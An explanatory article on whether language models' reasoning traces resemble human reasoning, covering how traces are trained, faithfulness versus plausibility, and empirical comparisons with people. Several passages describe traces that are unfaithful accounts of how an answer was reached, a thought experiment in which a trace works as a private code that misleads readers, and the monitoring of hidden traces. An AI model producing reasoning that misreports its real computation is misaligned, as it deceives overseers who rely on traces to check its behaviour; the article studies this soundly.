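# Should AI systems reason like people? Human-likeness as a training target, and the risk of rewarding its appearance

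## How language models come to write out their reasoning

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In 2022 researchers found that such models answer more hard questions correctly if they write out intermediate steps first, and since 2024 AI companies have released models that do this by default. The text a model writes before its answer is its reasoning trace, which much of the literature calls a chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long trace before answering. Many traces read like a person thinking aloud, with "wait", "hmm" and changes of mind. Researchers disagree about how far this resemblance extends beyond the wording, and about whether developers should aim for it at all.

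### Tokens and human text

Language models take in and put out tokens: whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During pretraining, the longest stage of training, developers take existing documents and adjust the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour) so that the token which really came next becomes more probable. In symbols, training lowers

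$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. The sum falls when the model's predictions match the document, and for no other reason. A wrong proof in the training text counts for as much as a right one.

People wrote most of the text used to pretrain language models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the complete recipe, including the data, for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens from crawled sources and a large stock of academic PDFs. Such text contains many explanations, including textbook solutions, lecture notes and forum threads in which someone tries one approach, gives up and tries another. A model that continues a mathematics question in the most probable way will therefore tend to continue it much as a person would, even before anyone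 has trained it to reason. The Olmo team also included ready-made reasoning traces in a later training stage of 100 billion tokens, so its model had already seen examples of written-out reasoning when dedicated reasoning training began.

### Asking for steps

The easiest way to get a reasoning trace is to ask for one in the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples before each question. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The example showed that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11, rather than giving only the answer. They then asked the model how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after examples that gave only answers, but after worked examples it wrote out the subtraction and addition and correctly answered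 9.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and added only the sentence "Let's think step by step". They then fed the steps back to the model with a second prompt asking for the answer. On GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, the added sentence raised the accuracy of an OpenAI model from 10.4% to 40.7%. Worked examples produced a larger gain in PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9%. At the time, Wei and colleagues saw gains only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than they did without them.

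Neither experiment involved training, so no parameters changed and no answers or traces were rewarded. The prompt only made one kind of continuation more likely. When the prompt contained examples, the steps sounded human because the examples did. When it added only a single sentence, they presumably sounded human because similar phrases tend to precede worked solutions in human text. Wei and colleagues conceded that the output could pass for an ordinary solution, but they preferred "chain of thought" to convey that it mimics a step-by-step thought process. They said it remained an open question what the model computes on the way to an answer.

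They also ran two controls. In one, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps. In the other, it answered first and wrote the steps afterwards. Both variants scored about the same as using no steps, so in those models the steps helped because of their content, and only when they came before the answer.

### Training on written examples

Prompting draws on a tendency the model already has. Developers can strengthen it by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen texts. Researchers trained models on written-out solutions as early as 2017, but Wei and colleagues note that good solutions are expensive to produce in quantity. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) still describes reasoning training as usually starting with the imitation of detailed solutions written by people.

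Fine-tuning again trains the model to predict the next token, now on the example's trace and answer. This directly pushes the model's trace to match the example token by token, so the objective penalizes even a sound step if it is worded differently.

Another model can supply the examples far more cheaply. Distillation means training one model to copy another's outputs, in this case its reasoning traces. The Olmo team assembled about 2.3 million fine-tuning examples this way. The traces for mathematics and code came largely from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and those for chat and safety from DeepSeek-R1. The team then filtered out unfinished traces, code that failed its tests, heavy repetition and text with too many Chinese characters. Any human-sounding language in the resulting model's traces is therefore at least partly copied from other models.

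Training a model to copy another model's traces helps only up to a point. When Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned their model further on traces from Qwen3 32B, its performance got worse. They instead paired each Qwen3 32B response with one from a much weaker 0.6-billion-parameter model and trained their own model to favour the better of the two. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, the larger Olmo model scored 66.2% after fine-tuning and 70.7% after this preference stage. Because the paired responses contained traces, the training signal again covered the trace.

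### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning does not need examples to copy. The model attempts a problem, the attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the score comes from an automatic check of the final answer, such as whether a number matches the known solution or code passes its tests.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1, generally considered the first reasoning model, and credited reinforcement learning with teaching it to break problems down and correct its mistakes. On the 2024 AIME math exam, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. The announcement did not describe the training method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), starting with R1-Zero, an experimental model that was not fine-tuned on examples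 before reinforcement learning.

For each question R1-Zero made 16 attempts. An attempt with the right answer earned a point, and there was a further reward for putting the trace between a pair of markers. The algorithm then compared each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and all 16 keep to the format. Each right attempt gets an $A_i$ of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the right attempts and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. The check covers only the answer and the format, but training also changes the trace, because $A_i$ applies to every token in the attempt. A muddled trace that reaches the right answer therefore gets the same $A_i$ as a clear one.

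R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% in 10,400 training steps. Its traces grew longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent. DeepSeek's researchers call this an "aha moment" and present it as a reasoning strategy that emerged on its own. That is fair in the sense that the reward did not specifically favor "wait". But reinforcement learning can only amplify what a model already writes occasionally, and R1-Zero's base model had learned its vocabulary from existing text.

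R1-Zero's traces were also hard to read, and they mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek had annotators rewrite some of these traces in a natural, conversational style and a language model rewrite more in the same style. People checked the results, and DeepSeek fine-tuned on several thousand of them before starting reinforcement learning again. *DeepSeek-R1* says the company did this mainly for the product, because users find a trace more engaging when it follows first-person thinking. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". The researchers warn that the style may create unwarranted trust, and they attribute the vivid patterns in the traces primarily to their own engineering.

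R1's training also included rewards on the trace itself. One increased with the share of the trace's words that were in the target language, which made the text more readable but slightly reduced performance. Another came from a safety model that scored the trace together with the answer. The reward for helpfulness was based only on the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. Kempt and Lavie describe training in which people rank whole solutions for quality and coherence, and a model learns to produce the kind of path to an answer that people prefer. Knowing that a model was trained by reinforcement learning is therefore not enough to tell whether the look of its trace was rewarded.

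Developers commonly combine these methods. Reinforcement learning raised the larger Olmo model's score on the 2025 AIME from 70.7% to 72.5%, and then to 78.1% when the team extended the run from 750 steps to 2,300.

### What happens between one token and the next

To produce one token, a model passes all the text so far through its layers. Each layer turns numbers into further numbers, the activations, and the last one yields a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and the process starts over on the slightly longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as

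$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

where $S_0$ is the user's question, $\mathcal{M}$ is the model and $\oplus$ means "append". A great deal of arithmetic goes into each pass, and a single token comes out.

They propose regarding the trace as stored state, the information that one round of a computation leaves for the next. They compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets completely every ten seconds, which leaves time to read the board and add one word. The person would write down whatever they needed for the next interval, such as partial results, abbreviations, and perhaps private symbols. Much of their thinking would never reach the board. Working systems do keep activations from earlier passes to save time, but the model could recompute everything in that cache from the tokens, so the comparison holds.

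This also explains why writing things down helps. A model can do only a fixed amount of work in one pass, but a trace lets it spread a problem over many passes. Kempt and Lavie cite a 2024 theoretical result that the type of network behind these models can solve strictly more problems with a trace than in a single step.

A sequence from mathematics shows how little of the work a state has to reveal. The Catalan numbers begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and a program can calculate each from those before it. To reach 42 it computes

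$$1 \cdot 14 + 1 \cdot 5 + 2 \cdot 2 + 5 \cdot 1 + 14 \cdot 1$$

but the list it leaves behind contains none of those products, and a reader could not recover the formula from the list with any certainty. Levy and colleagues then alter the program so that it adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts 10 from every number it reads. Now the list runs 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. The program works as well as before, and anyone who takes the numbers at face value goes wrong. By analogy, a sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might be doing some job in the computation other than the one it describes.

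The shifted list proves that a trace could work as a private code, but it is not evidence that any model's trace does. Levy and colleagues doubt that it would, hypothesizing that pretraining on so much human language may incline a model to use words in their ordinary sense, because an elaborate code would depart from everything in the training data or take extra computation to maintain. However, they think existing experiments have already shown the narrower point that traces are unfaithful, meaning that they don't accurately describe what caused the answer.

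### Summaries, and a disagreement

Most people who use a commercial reasoning model never see its trace. For o1, OpenAI chose to show a model-generated summary instead, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to monitor the hidden text for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI argued that, for monitoring to work, it must not train "any policy compliance or user preferences" onto the trace, and a trace without that training may contain things unfit for customers. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the developer Simon Willison takes "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train their models on its traces (distillation). In February 2025 OpenAI began to show more detail for a later model, o3-mini, but Noam Brown of OpenAI noted that these were still not the raw traces, according to Mezha.Media's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3 mini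 reasoning process in more detail* (2025).

Google DeepMind and Anthropic also withhold their models' reasoning traces, according to Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* Outside researchers therefore do much of their work on open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Olmo, whose traces anyone can generate and read in full. Every researcher who spoke to the magazine accepted that negative findings from these models may not apply to the newest commercial ones.

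In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a well-known open question in mathematics. For the same essay, Quanta Magazine asked Sébastien Bubeck, of OpenAI's technical staff, whether anything outside the model's own trace had helped. Bubeck replied that the trace was public and that "the model is reasoning like a human would". Quanta points out that OpenAI had instead released a rewritten summary, which two human experts produced with the help of another model.

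Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, calls reasoning traces "mumblings". He does not dispute that the models work, but he hypothesizes that they perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, which is closer to pattern matching than to reasoning. In his view, the tokens in a trace make a good answer more likely to come next, much as muttering can help a person remember something, and the particular words hardly matter. He doubts that a language model would describe its reasoning step by step before giving a solution, because the way developers train these models makes that much harder than guessing the solution.

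Bubeck and Kambhampati disagree about whether the meaning of the words in a trace affects the model's answer. If a model reasons as people do, a false step in its trace should mislead it, as it would a person. Kambhampati's laboratory reported in 2025 that replacing correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones did not lower a model's performance on a formal reasoning task.

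## What it could mean for a model to reason like a person

Bubeck's remark to Quanta Magazine that OpenAI's model reasons as a human would could mean at least four things. The model might give the answers people give, including their mistakes. It might spend the most effort on the problems that take people the most effort. It might write the steps a person would write. Or its internal computation might follow the same procedure as a person's thinking. The trace he cited is evidence about the written steps, but his wording suggests a claim about the procedure.

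### Four kinds of likeness

A model's errors reveal more about how it reasons than its correct answers do, because any sound method leads to the correct answer. People are more likely to call an argument valid when they agree with its conclusion, even though validity doesn't depend on whether the conclusion is true. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models have the same bias. It also describes a test in which GPT-4 was asked to count the letters in a list. The model was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. This is unlike human error, since a person who can count to 30 can also count to 29. A model can therefore resemble people on one task and not on another, so a claim that it reasons like a person has to specify the task.

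Likeness in effort means that the problems that take people longer also take the model longer, so it can only be measured over a range of problems. Researchers usually measure effort by time in people and can measure it by the length of the trace in a model. The correlation between the two is called cost alignment. A correlation ignores scale, so a model could match people closely on this measure while being a thousand times faster. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, object to treating length as effort. They point out that researchers have celebrated longer traces as a sign that a model is learning to reason and shorter ones as a sign that it is learning to reason efficiently.

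A model's written steps can resemble a person's. This is a likeness between texts, and it is the kind that training on human text produces most directly. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) gives the example of models following "smoke" with "fire" because the two words often appear together in the training text as effect and cause. The output then has the form of an inference to the best explanation, whatever process produced it.

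A model's internal computation is like a person's if it works out the same intermediate results, in the same order and by the same operations. Neither the model's answer nor its reasoning trace is enough on its own to establish this.

### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) argued that fully understanding any information-processing machine requires separate explanations at three levels. His example was a supermarket cash register. The top level covers what the machine computes and why. A register adds because of what shoppers expect of a bill. For example, the order of the goods shouldn't matter, and buying an item and returning it should cost nothing, and expectations like these define addition. The middle level covers how the machine represents numbers and the procedure it uses to combine them, such as Arabic numerals added from the right with carrying. The bottom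 level is the hardware.

Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected. A child who adds two numbers from right to left may be using the same procedure as the cash register, despite having neurons instead of transistors. Two of his contemporaries built a machine out of Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, that ran the standard procedure for never losing at tic-tac-toe. On Marr's account, a language model could use the same procedure as a person even though its hardware is nothing like a brain.

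Matching answers are evidence of likeness at the top level, at least for the problems tested. Likeness in internal computation belongs to the middle level, where *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) places research on the representations and algorithms inside trained networks. Errors and effort are indirect evidence about the middle level. For example, an addition error consistent with a forgotten carry suggests that the solver adds by carrying. Psychologists have long inferred mental procedures from reaction times and patterns of mistakes, and Ku and colleagues recommend similar behavioural methods for language models.

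Written steps can belong to more than one level of this scheme. If the task is to show the working, the steps are part of the output and belong to the top level. If the model needs the steps to reach the answer, they are also part of the procedure, though they may leave most of it out. Marr also noted that the choice of procedure often depends on the representation. For example, multiplication is easy with Arabic numerals and hard with Roman ones. Two solvers that represent 17 differently inside may therefore share very little of their procedure, even if they write similar steps.

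### Approved, legible, plausible, faithful

A trace is human-like if it resembles what people do in some stated respect. Four other properties are easy to mistake for this one:

- **Approved:** people who rate the output, or a model standing in for them, score it highly.
- **Legible:** a person can follow what it says.
- **Plausible:** it convinces a reader as an account of how the solver reached the answer.
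- **Faithful:** it is accurate as an account of what caused the answer.

Levy and colleagues distinguish plausible traces from faithful ones. A plausible trace presents *a* valid path to the solution, but it may not correspond to *the* computation that the model performed. Faithfulness is a relation between the trace and that computation, so unlike approval, legibility and plausibility, it doesn't depend on who is reading.

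These properties don't always occur together. Suppose four solvers, who could be people or programs, each multiply 17 by 24 and hand in an answer with some working.

The first does long multiplication. Four 7s are 28, so it puts down 8 and carries 2, and it goes on to write 4 × 17 = 68, 20 × 17 = 340 and 68 + 340 = 408. The second has the product memorized. It recalls 408 at once and then writes the same three lines. The third notices that 17 and 24 both lie 3.5 away from 20.5, and uses the difference of two squares:

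$$17 \times 24 = (20.5 - 3.5)(20.5 + 3.5) = 20.5^2 - 3.5^2 = 420.25 - 12.25 = 408$$

It writes exactly that. The fourth does long multiplication but leaves out the carried 2. It gets 4 × 17 = 48, adds 340, and reports 388 and the steps it used, without detecting the mistake.

The human standard in the table is ordinary adults who learned long multiplication at school. The table also assumes that the reader remembers some algebra and that the rater gives good marks only for right answers with clear working.

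| | Multiplies and writes it | Recalls 408, writes the same lines | Uses 20.5² − 3.5² and says so | Forgets the carry, reports 388 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like answer or error | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human-like written steps | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Human-like procedure | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Approved | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Legible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
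| Faithful | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Effort is missing because a single problem can't show which problems take a solver longer. The second solver would also complicate that measurement because its written working is as long as the first solver's, even though it did none of the multiplication.

The first two solvers hand in identical pages, so a reader can't tell them apart without an experiment, such as altering a line of the working to see whether the answer changes. The third solver's account is true, but a reader might suspect that it found the answer some other way and added the algebra to impress. The fourth solver's working contains a false equation but is still faithful, because that equation produced 388. The rater rejects this honest account but approves the second solver's, which was made up.

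People also do what the second solver does. A pupil who already knows the answer, for example, may write out the working because the teacher gives marks for it. Kambhampati and colleagues cite a 1977 paper by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson to support the point that people's after-the-fact explanations serve to teach or convince, and may reveal little about their actual thinking. A model that resembled people in every respect would presumably share this habit, so its explanations wouldn't necessarily be faithful to its reasoning.

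In odder cases, an explanation can have just one of the five properties. A printout of every arithmetic operation inside a network that computed 408 would be faithful, but nobody could follow it or find it convincing. If a program answered within a millisecond and wrote that it had counted out 408 pebbles, its explanation would be legible, but no one would believe it. A page of invented notation might persuade a reader who can't follow it that this is how computers multiply, but a rater who wants short working would mark it down. A rater who looks only at the final number might approve a string of random characters that ends in 408. If a program looked the answer up and then produced a scrawl like the ones people leave on scrap paper, the scrawl would be human-like but have none of the other four properties.

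### Which people?

The table would change with a different human standard. Someone who practises mental arithmetic might well use the difference of squares, so by that person's standard the third solver's steps and procedure are human-like. The fourth solver's slip is typical of a novice or a tired adult, but an expert would rarely make it. A model trained to match experts should therefore learn to avoid the slip, while one trained to match schoolchildren should learn to make it about as often as they do.

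Averaging people's answers is no safer, because it can produce an answer that nobody gave. If three people out of four answer 408 and the fourth answers 388, the mean is 403. A model that reproduced the whole spread of answers would give the wrong answer, 388, a quarter of the time. A model that always gave the most common answer would never make that mistake, so it would be more reliable than the group it was copying.

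The remaining candidate is an idealized reasoner, who follows the rules of logic and probability without error. People don't. For any two events, those rules require

$$P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

but when psychologists collect people's estimates of the four probabilities, the sum departs from zero in a systematic way. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4's estimates depart from it in a similar pattern. By the standard of typical people that counts as a success, and by the standard of the ideal reasoner both fail. A developer can't aim for both where they conflict.

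Developers could also end up with an idealized standard by accident. Ku and colleagues describe a study in which language models had to predict how people choose between gambles. The predicted choices were far more rational than the ones people actually make. If a developer used such a model to judge which of two traces was more human-like, it might favour the tidier one for the same reason. Published solutions probably also contribute to an idealized standard, since textbook authors usually leave out their false starts.

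Kempt and Lavie think that critics often expect too much of models. Most people, most of the time, lack the skill that Aristotle, Newton or the mathematician Terence Tao brought to their fields, and Kempt and Lavie find it odd to demand that models solve problems that most people would get wrong. They would rather ask whether a model's reasoning is human-level, which depends on how well it performs, than whether it is human-like. The third solver easily meets the human-level standard.

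### Can a different process still be reasoning?

A model could perform at a human level through a process unlike any person's. Whether to call that process reasoning is partly a matter of definition, but the label affects what people think the model can do and how far they trust it.

Kempt and Lavie argue that when a reasoning model imitates a person thinking a problem through, it is reasoning. They define reasoning as an ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and they hold that it "can, in fact, be purely behavioral". In their view, the imitation qualifies because the model works from its own output, so it can correct itself and arrive at information it didn't start with. They add that people often learn to reason the same way, by copying others and using shortcuts whose principles they don't fully grasp.

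Kempt and Lavie concede that the process is "fundamentally different" from human reasoning because it lacks common sense and grounding in experience of the world, which makes it brittle. They discuss an argument by Felin and Holweg that people reason from causal theories, which let them rule out some things in advance, while a language model has only statistical regularities to go on. Kempt and Lavie accept this difference but deny that it shows models can't reason, given how much they can do. A weakness of their definition is that it isn't purely behavioural. A pocket calculator also solves 17 × 24, and if it isn't reasoning, that must be because it lacks an "intellectual capacity" of its own, which is a condition on what lies behind the behaviour.

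Some philosophers state such a condition explicitly. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) discusses Paul Boghossian's view that a person who infers a conclusion must *take* the premises to support it. The first solver meets this condition if it regards 68 and 340 as its reason for answering 408. The fourth solver may meet it too, since it treats 48 as a reason in the same way, even though 48 is a bad reason. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum consider the condition too intellectually demanding for most inference. They think a rule built into a system's architecture can guide it from premise to conclusion even if the system has no view about the rule. A language model is much more likely to count as inferring on their account than on Boghossian's.

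Other papers set a lower standard for reasoning, or none. *Language and Thought* (2025) requires only that a model make reasonably good inferences across many of the domains people reason about, and do so by more than memorization. It concludes that language models already meet this standard. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) finds no meaningful difference between "reasoning" in these models and inference, and favors studying measurable properties of the inference instead.

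The opposing charge is that people believe a model reasons because that word is used to describe it. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott, in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and then took the names as accurate descriptions. He called these names "wishful mnemonics" and suggested calling the main loop "G0034" instead, to see whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. The essay *Truly Part of You* repeats one of his examples. A program that records happiness as a kind of STATE-OF-MIND seems to know something about happiness, but this looks much more doubtful when the label is changed to G1073.

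In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) applies the complaint to modern AI, including tests with names like "reading comprehension" that measure only a narrow version of the skill. She argues that such terms mislead the public and can unconsciously influence experts too, even if they are meant as shorthand and the engineers know their program doesn't read as people do.

Kambhampati and colleagues make the same criticism of the terms "reasoning trace" and "thinking", and prefer "intermediate tokens" or "derivational trace". They say that human-like reasoning is too hard to define, and that they mainly care whether the trace leads to the answer by logic a person could check. One of their arguments is about the "aha" in DeepSeek's traces. They write that a person who says "aha" has had a sudden change of mind, whereas a model has no such internal state, and its next pass differs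 from the previous one only by the added token. That conclusion is premature, because a person's change of mind comes before the word, and something comparable could happen in the model's activations before it produces the token. Later passes could recompute it from the text. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and the word "aha" is poor evidence either way.

McDermott applied the phrase "until proven innocent" to the researcher who names a loop "UNDERSTAND", which puts the burden of proof on whoever chose the name. Kempt and Lavie can partly meet that burden because they rely on the model's behaviour, and a model that solves hard problems would still solve them if everyone called its trace G0034. But the new name would give no reason to assume that the trace reports how the model found its answer, since their definition doesn't require a faithful trace. This matters because a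 trace can be false, as when the second solver recalled 408 and wrote out a multiplication it never did.

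## Measuring likeness in answers, errors and effort

Researchers can give a model and people the same problems and compare their answers, errors and effort without trusting the model's reasoning trace. A likeness found in one model may be absent from the next. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* reports that OpenAI's earlier models showed human-like biases but ChatGPT did not.

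### Predicting what people choose

Most models that answer like people do so as a by-product of training on human text, but Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Centaur for this purpose. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments that they had transcribed into text. The collection holds 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people, in tasks such as remembering items or choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each document records one participant's whole session. Training penalized wrong predictions only at the points where the participant responded, so Centaur learned to predict the choice a person would make, whether or not it was a good one.

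Binz and colleagues kept back a tenth of the participants in each experiment and scored the model on them by

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(\text{choice}_i)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the choice the person actually made. Lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and a set of specialized models that psychologists use for particular tasks 0.56. Put differently, Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialized models. It beat the specialized models in all but one experiment.

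Centaur also did well when the experiment itself was new. On a task with three slot machines, which Psych-101 doesn't contain, it scored 0.42, compared with 0.62 for Llama and 0.98 for a specialized model fitted to the two-machine version. The result for logical reasoning is harder to interpret. The researchers had deliberately left this subject out of the training data, and on items based on the Law School Admission Test, Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92. An even guess among five options, as on the real test, would score about 1.61, so the improvement doesn't necessarily show that Centaur can predict which answer a person will pick.

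In these tests the model could see the participant's earlier choices. Behaving like a person from start to finish is more difficult, so Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play three of the tasks alone, with its own earlier choices as input. In one gambling task it earned about as much as people, averaging 54.1 points compared with their 52.8. In another it reproduced both the average and the range of people's strategies.

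Critics object that Centaur predicts choices without explaining them. A network with 70 billion parameters may forecast that someone will pick the left-hand slot machine, but the forecast doesn't identify the procedure the person followed. In Marr's terms, Centaur matches people at the top level but doesn't show what happens at the middle level. Binz and colleagues accept that the model is not yet a theory of cognition, and they give an example of how it might help produce one. In an experiment where people chose between two products using expert ratings, they asked a reasoning model to suggest what the participants were doing. Its answer was that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Written as a small program, this rule fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but much worse than Centaur. In every choice that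 Centaur predicted and the rule missed, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A program that blended the two considerations fitted as well as Centaur did. The explanation is this small, readable program, and Centaur helped the researchers find it by showing how much the first version had left unexplained.

### Gathering evidence and drawing conclusions

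A model can match people's overall success while making different mistakes. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) describes a game designed to detect this. The player has four buttons, each of which shows red or green when pressed. One shows red 90% of the time and the other three 50%. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, and up to three buttons may be unavailable in any round. The player then names the button they think is biased.

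Each button starts with a 25% chance of being the biased one. If button A shows red on the first press, Bayes' rule raises its chance to

$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.9}{0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.5} = 37.5\%$$

while a green would lower it to about 6%. The best strategy in this game is to press whichever available button currently has the highest chance and, at the end, to name the button with the highest chance overall. Even a perfect player wins only 67.8% of games, because the evidence is sometimes misleading.

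To find where a player went wrong, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have won with the evidence that player collected. The gap between 67.8% and this calculated rate is the player's sampling loss, which measures how poorly they chose their presses. The gap between the calculated rate and the player's actual success rate is the inference loss, which measures how poorly they used what they saw.

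People won about 61% of their games, with a sampling loss of 1.5 percentage points and an inference loss of 5.8. Reasoning models that wrote long traces lost about as much in total, but more of it came from sampling (5.1 points) than from inference (2.9). Comparing success rates alone would have hidden this difference.

Guiomar and colleagues also measured the effect of the traces by running eight models at both a low and a high reasoning setting. More reasoning cut the inference loss by 10.9 points on average but the sampling loss by only 3.0. A statistical model fitted to the choices suggests this was because longer traces made the language models less likely to forget old evidence or stick to their first impression, and more consistent in choosing the button that the evidence favoured. Guiomar and colleagues describe this as a shift towards human-like strategies. The models did move in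 that direction, but their average inference loss ended up at half the human figure, so they had moved past people towards the correct answer.

Traces helped much less with choosing what to press. Every language model had a higher sampling loss than people did, and the difference was significant in all but one condition. More thinking at that stage would probably not help, since gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, already used roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens on the sampling rounds and only 2,000 to 5,000 on the final decision.

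Training on human choices didn't help either. When Guiomar and colleagues had Centaur models play the game, the models performed near chance, no better than comparable Llama models. Centaur's success on other unfamiliar experiments therefore doesn't guarantee that it will choose like a human in every new one, even when the task, such as picking one of four buttons, is similar to those it was trained on.

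### Trace length and thinking time

Researchers usually calculate cost alignment from logarithms. If $C_i$ is the number of tokens in the model's trace on problem $i$ and $T_i$ is the average time people take on it, then

$$r = \operatorname{corr}(\log C_i, \log T_i)$$

The logarithms make the measure depend on ratios, so an increase from 2 to 4 seconds counts the same as one from 20 to 40. Researchers need only the length of the trace to calculate $r$, so they can measure the effort of some commercial models whose traces they aren't allowed to read.

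De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) started the current debate with *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. They gave DeepSeek-R1 seven tasks for which they had human response times. Two were arithmetic, in digits and in words. The others were syllogisms, judgments of logical consistency, relational reasoning (if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, who is tallest?), intuitive judgments about short stories, and visual puzzles on a coloured grid. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, give the main results as a mean correlation of 0.57 within tasks and 0.97 across them. MIT News reported that the problems needing the most processing from these models were "the very same problems" that people need time for.

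That is too strong for the results within tasks. A correlation of 0.57 means trace length accounts for about a third of the variation in people's times ($0.57^2 \approx 0.32$), and the correlation varies widely between tasks. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, quotes 0.43 for syllogisms and 0.27 for relational reasoning, which would be 18% and 7% of the variation.

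The correlation across tasks is much higher, but it is based on seven points, one average for each task. By the usual approximation, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to just under 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the seven tasks differ in many ways. For instance, people need longer to read a story than a sum, and any feature that puts the tasks in roughly the same order as the human times will produce a high correlation. The results within tasks are weaker but more informative, because they compare problems of the same kind.

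### Three objections and the replies

Three letters in *PNAS*, which published the study, questioned what these correlations show, and de Varda and colleagues replied to each. Hu and Wang summarize the exchange, though Yueqing Hu wrote one of the letters.

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, argued that if tokens measure the effort of thinking, using more of them should improve the answers. They raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b and found almost no change in accuracy on five of six tasks. They also noted that the model writes a lengthy trace for 2 + 2, and concluded that it may have learned how long a trace ought to look instead of adjusting its work to the problem. De Varda and colleagues replied that trace length is linked to accuracy and rises with known sources of difficulty, such as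 the number of digits in a sum. On this view, the trace for 2 + 2 only shows how the model handles the easiest problems. More effort might also fail to improve accuracy because reasoning models already get nearly everything right on several of these tasks.

Hu (2026), in *"Thinking traces" in large reasoning models*, objected that the tokens may be "performative scaffolding", text that influences what the model writes next without describing the computation behind it. De Varda and colleagues answered that a trace doesn't have to reveal the computation faithfully, any more than people's spoken accounts of their own thinking do. This reply works for cost alignment, which uses only the trace's length. A person who muttered nonsense while doing sums could still mutter for longer over the harder ones. The reply doesn't support using the trace as an explanation.

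Dujmović (2026), in *No deep insights into the alignment between human and deep learning reasoning processes*, argued that a bird's and a car's travel times could correlate closely, since longer journeys take both longer, without the car having wings. De Varda and colleagues agreed that their result doesn't show a shared algorithm and that more evidence is needed. But they defended it as a regularity that needs explaining at the "rational" level, meaning by what the problems require of any solver.

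### From matching behaviour to a shared mechanism

Dujmović's objection applies to answers and errors as much as to effort. Suppose one program adds two numbers digit by digit with carrying and writes a line for each digit. Another looks up the sum in a table, counts the digits, and writes that many lines of filler. Only the first program adds, but their answers are identical and their trace lengths correlate perfectly, so both have the same cost alignment with people.

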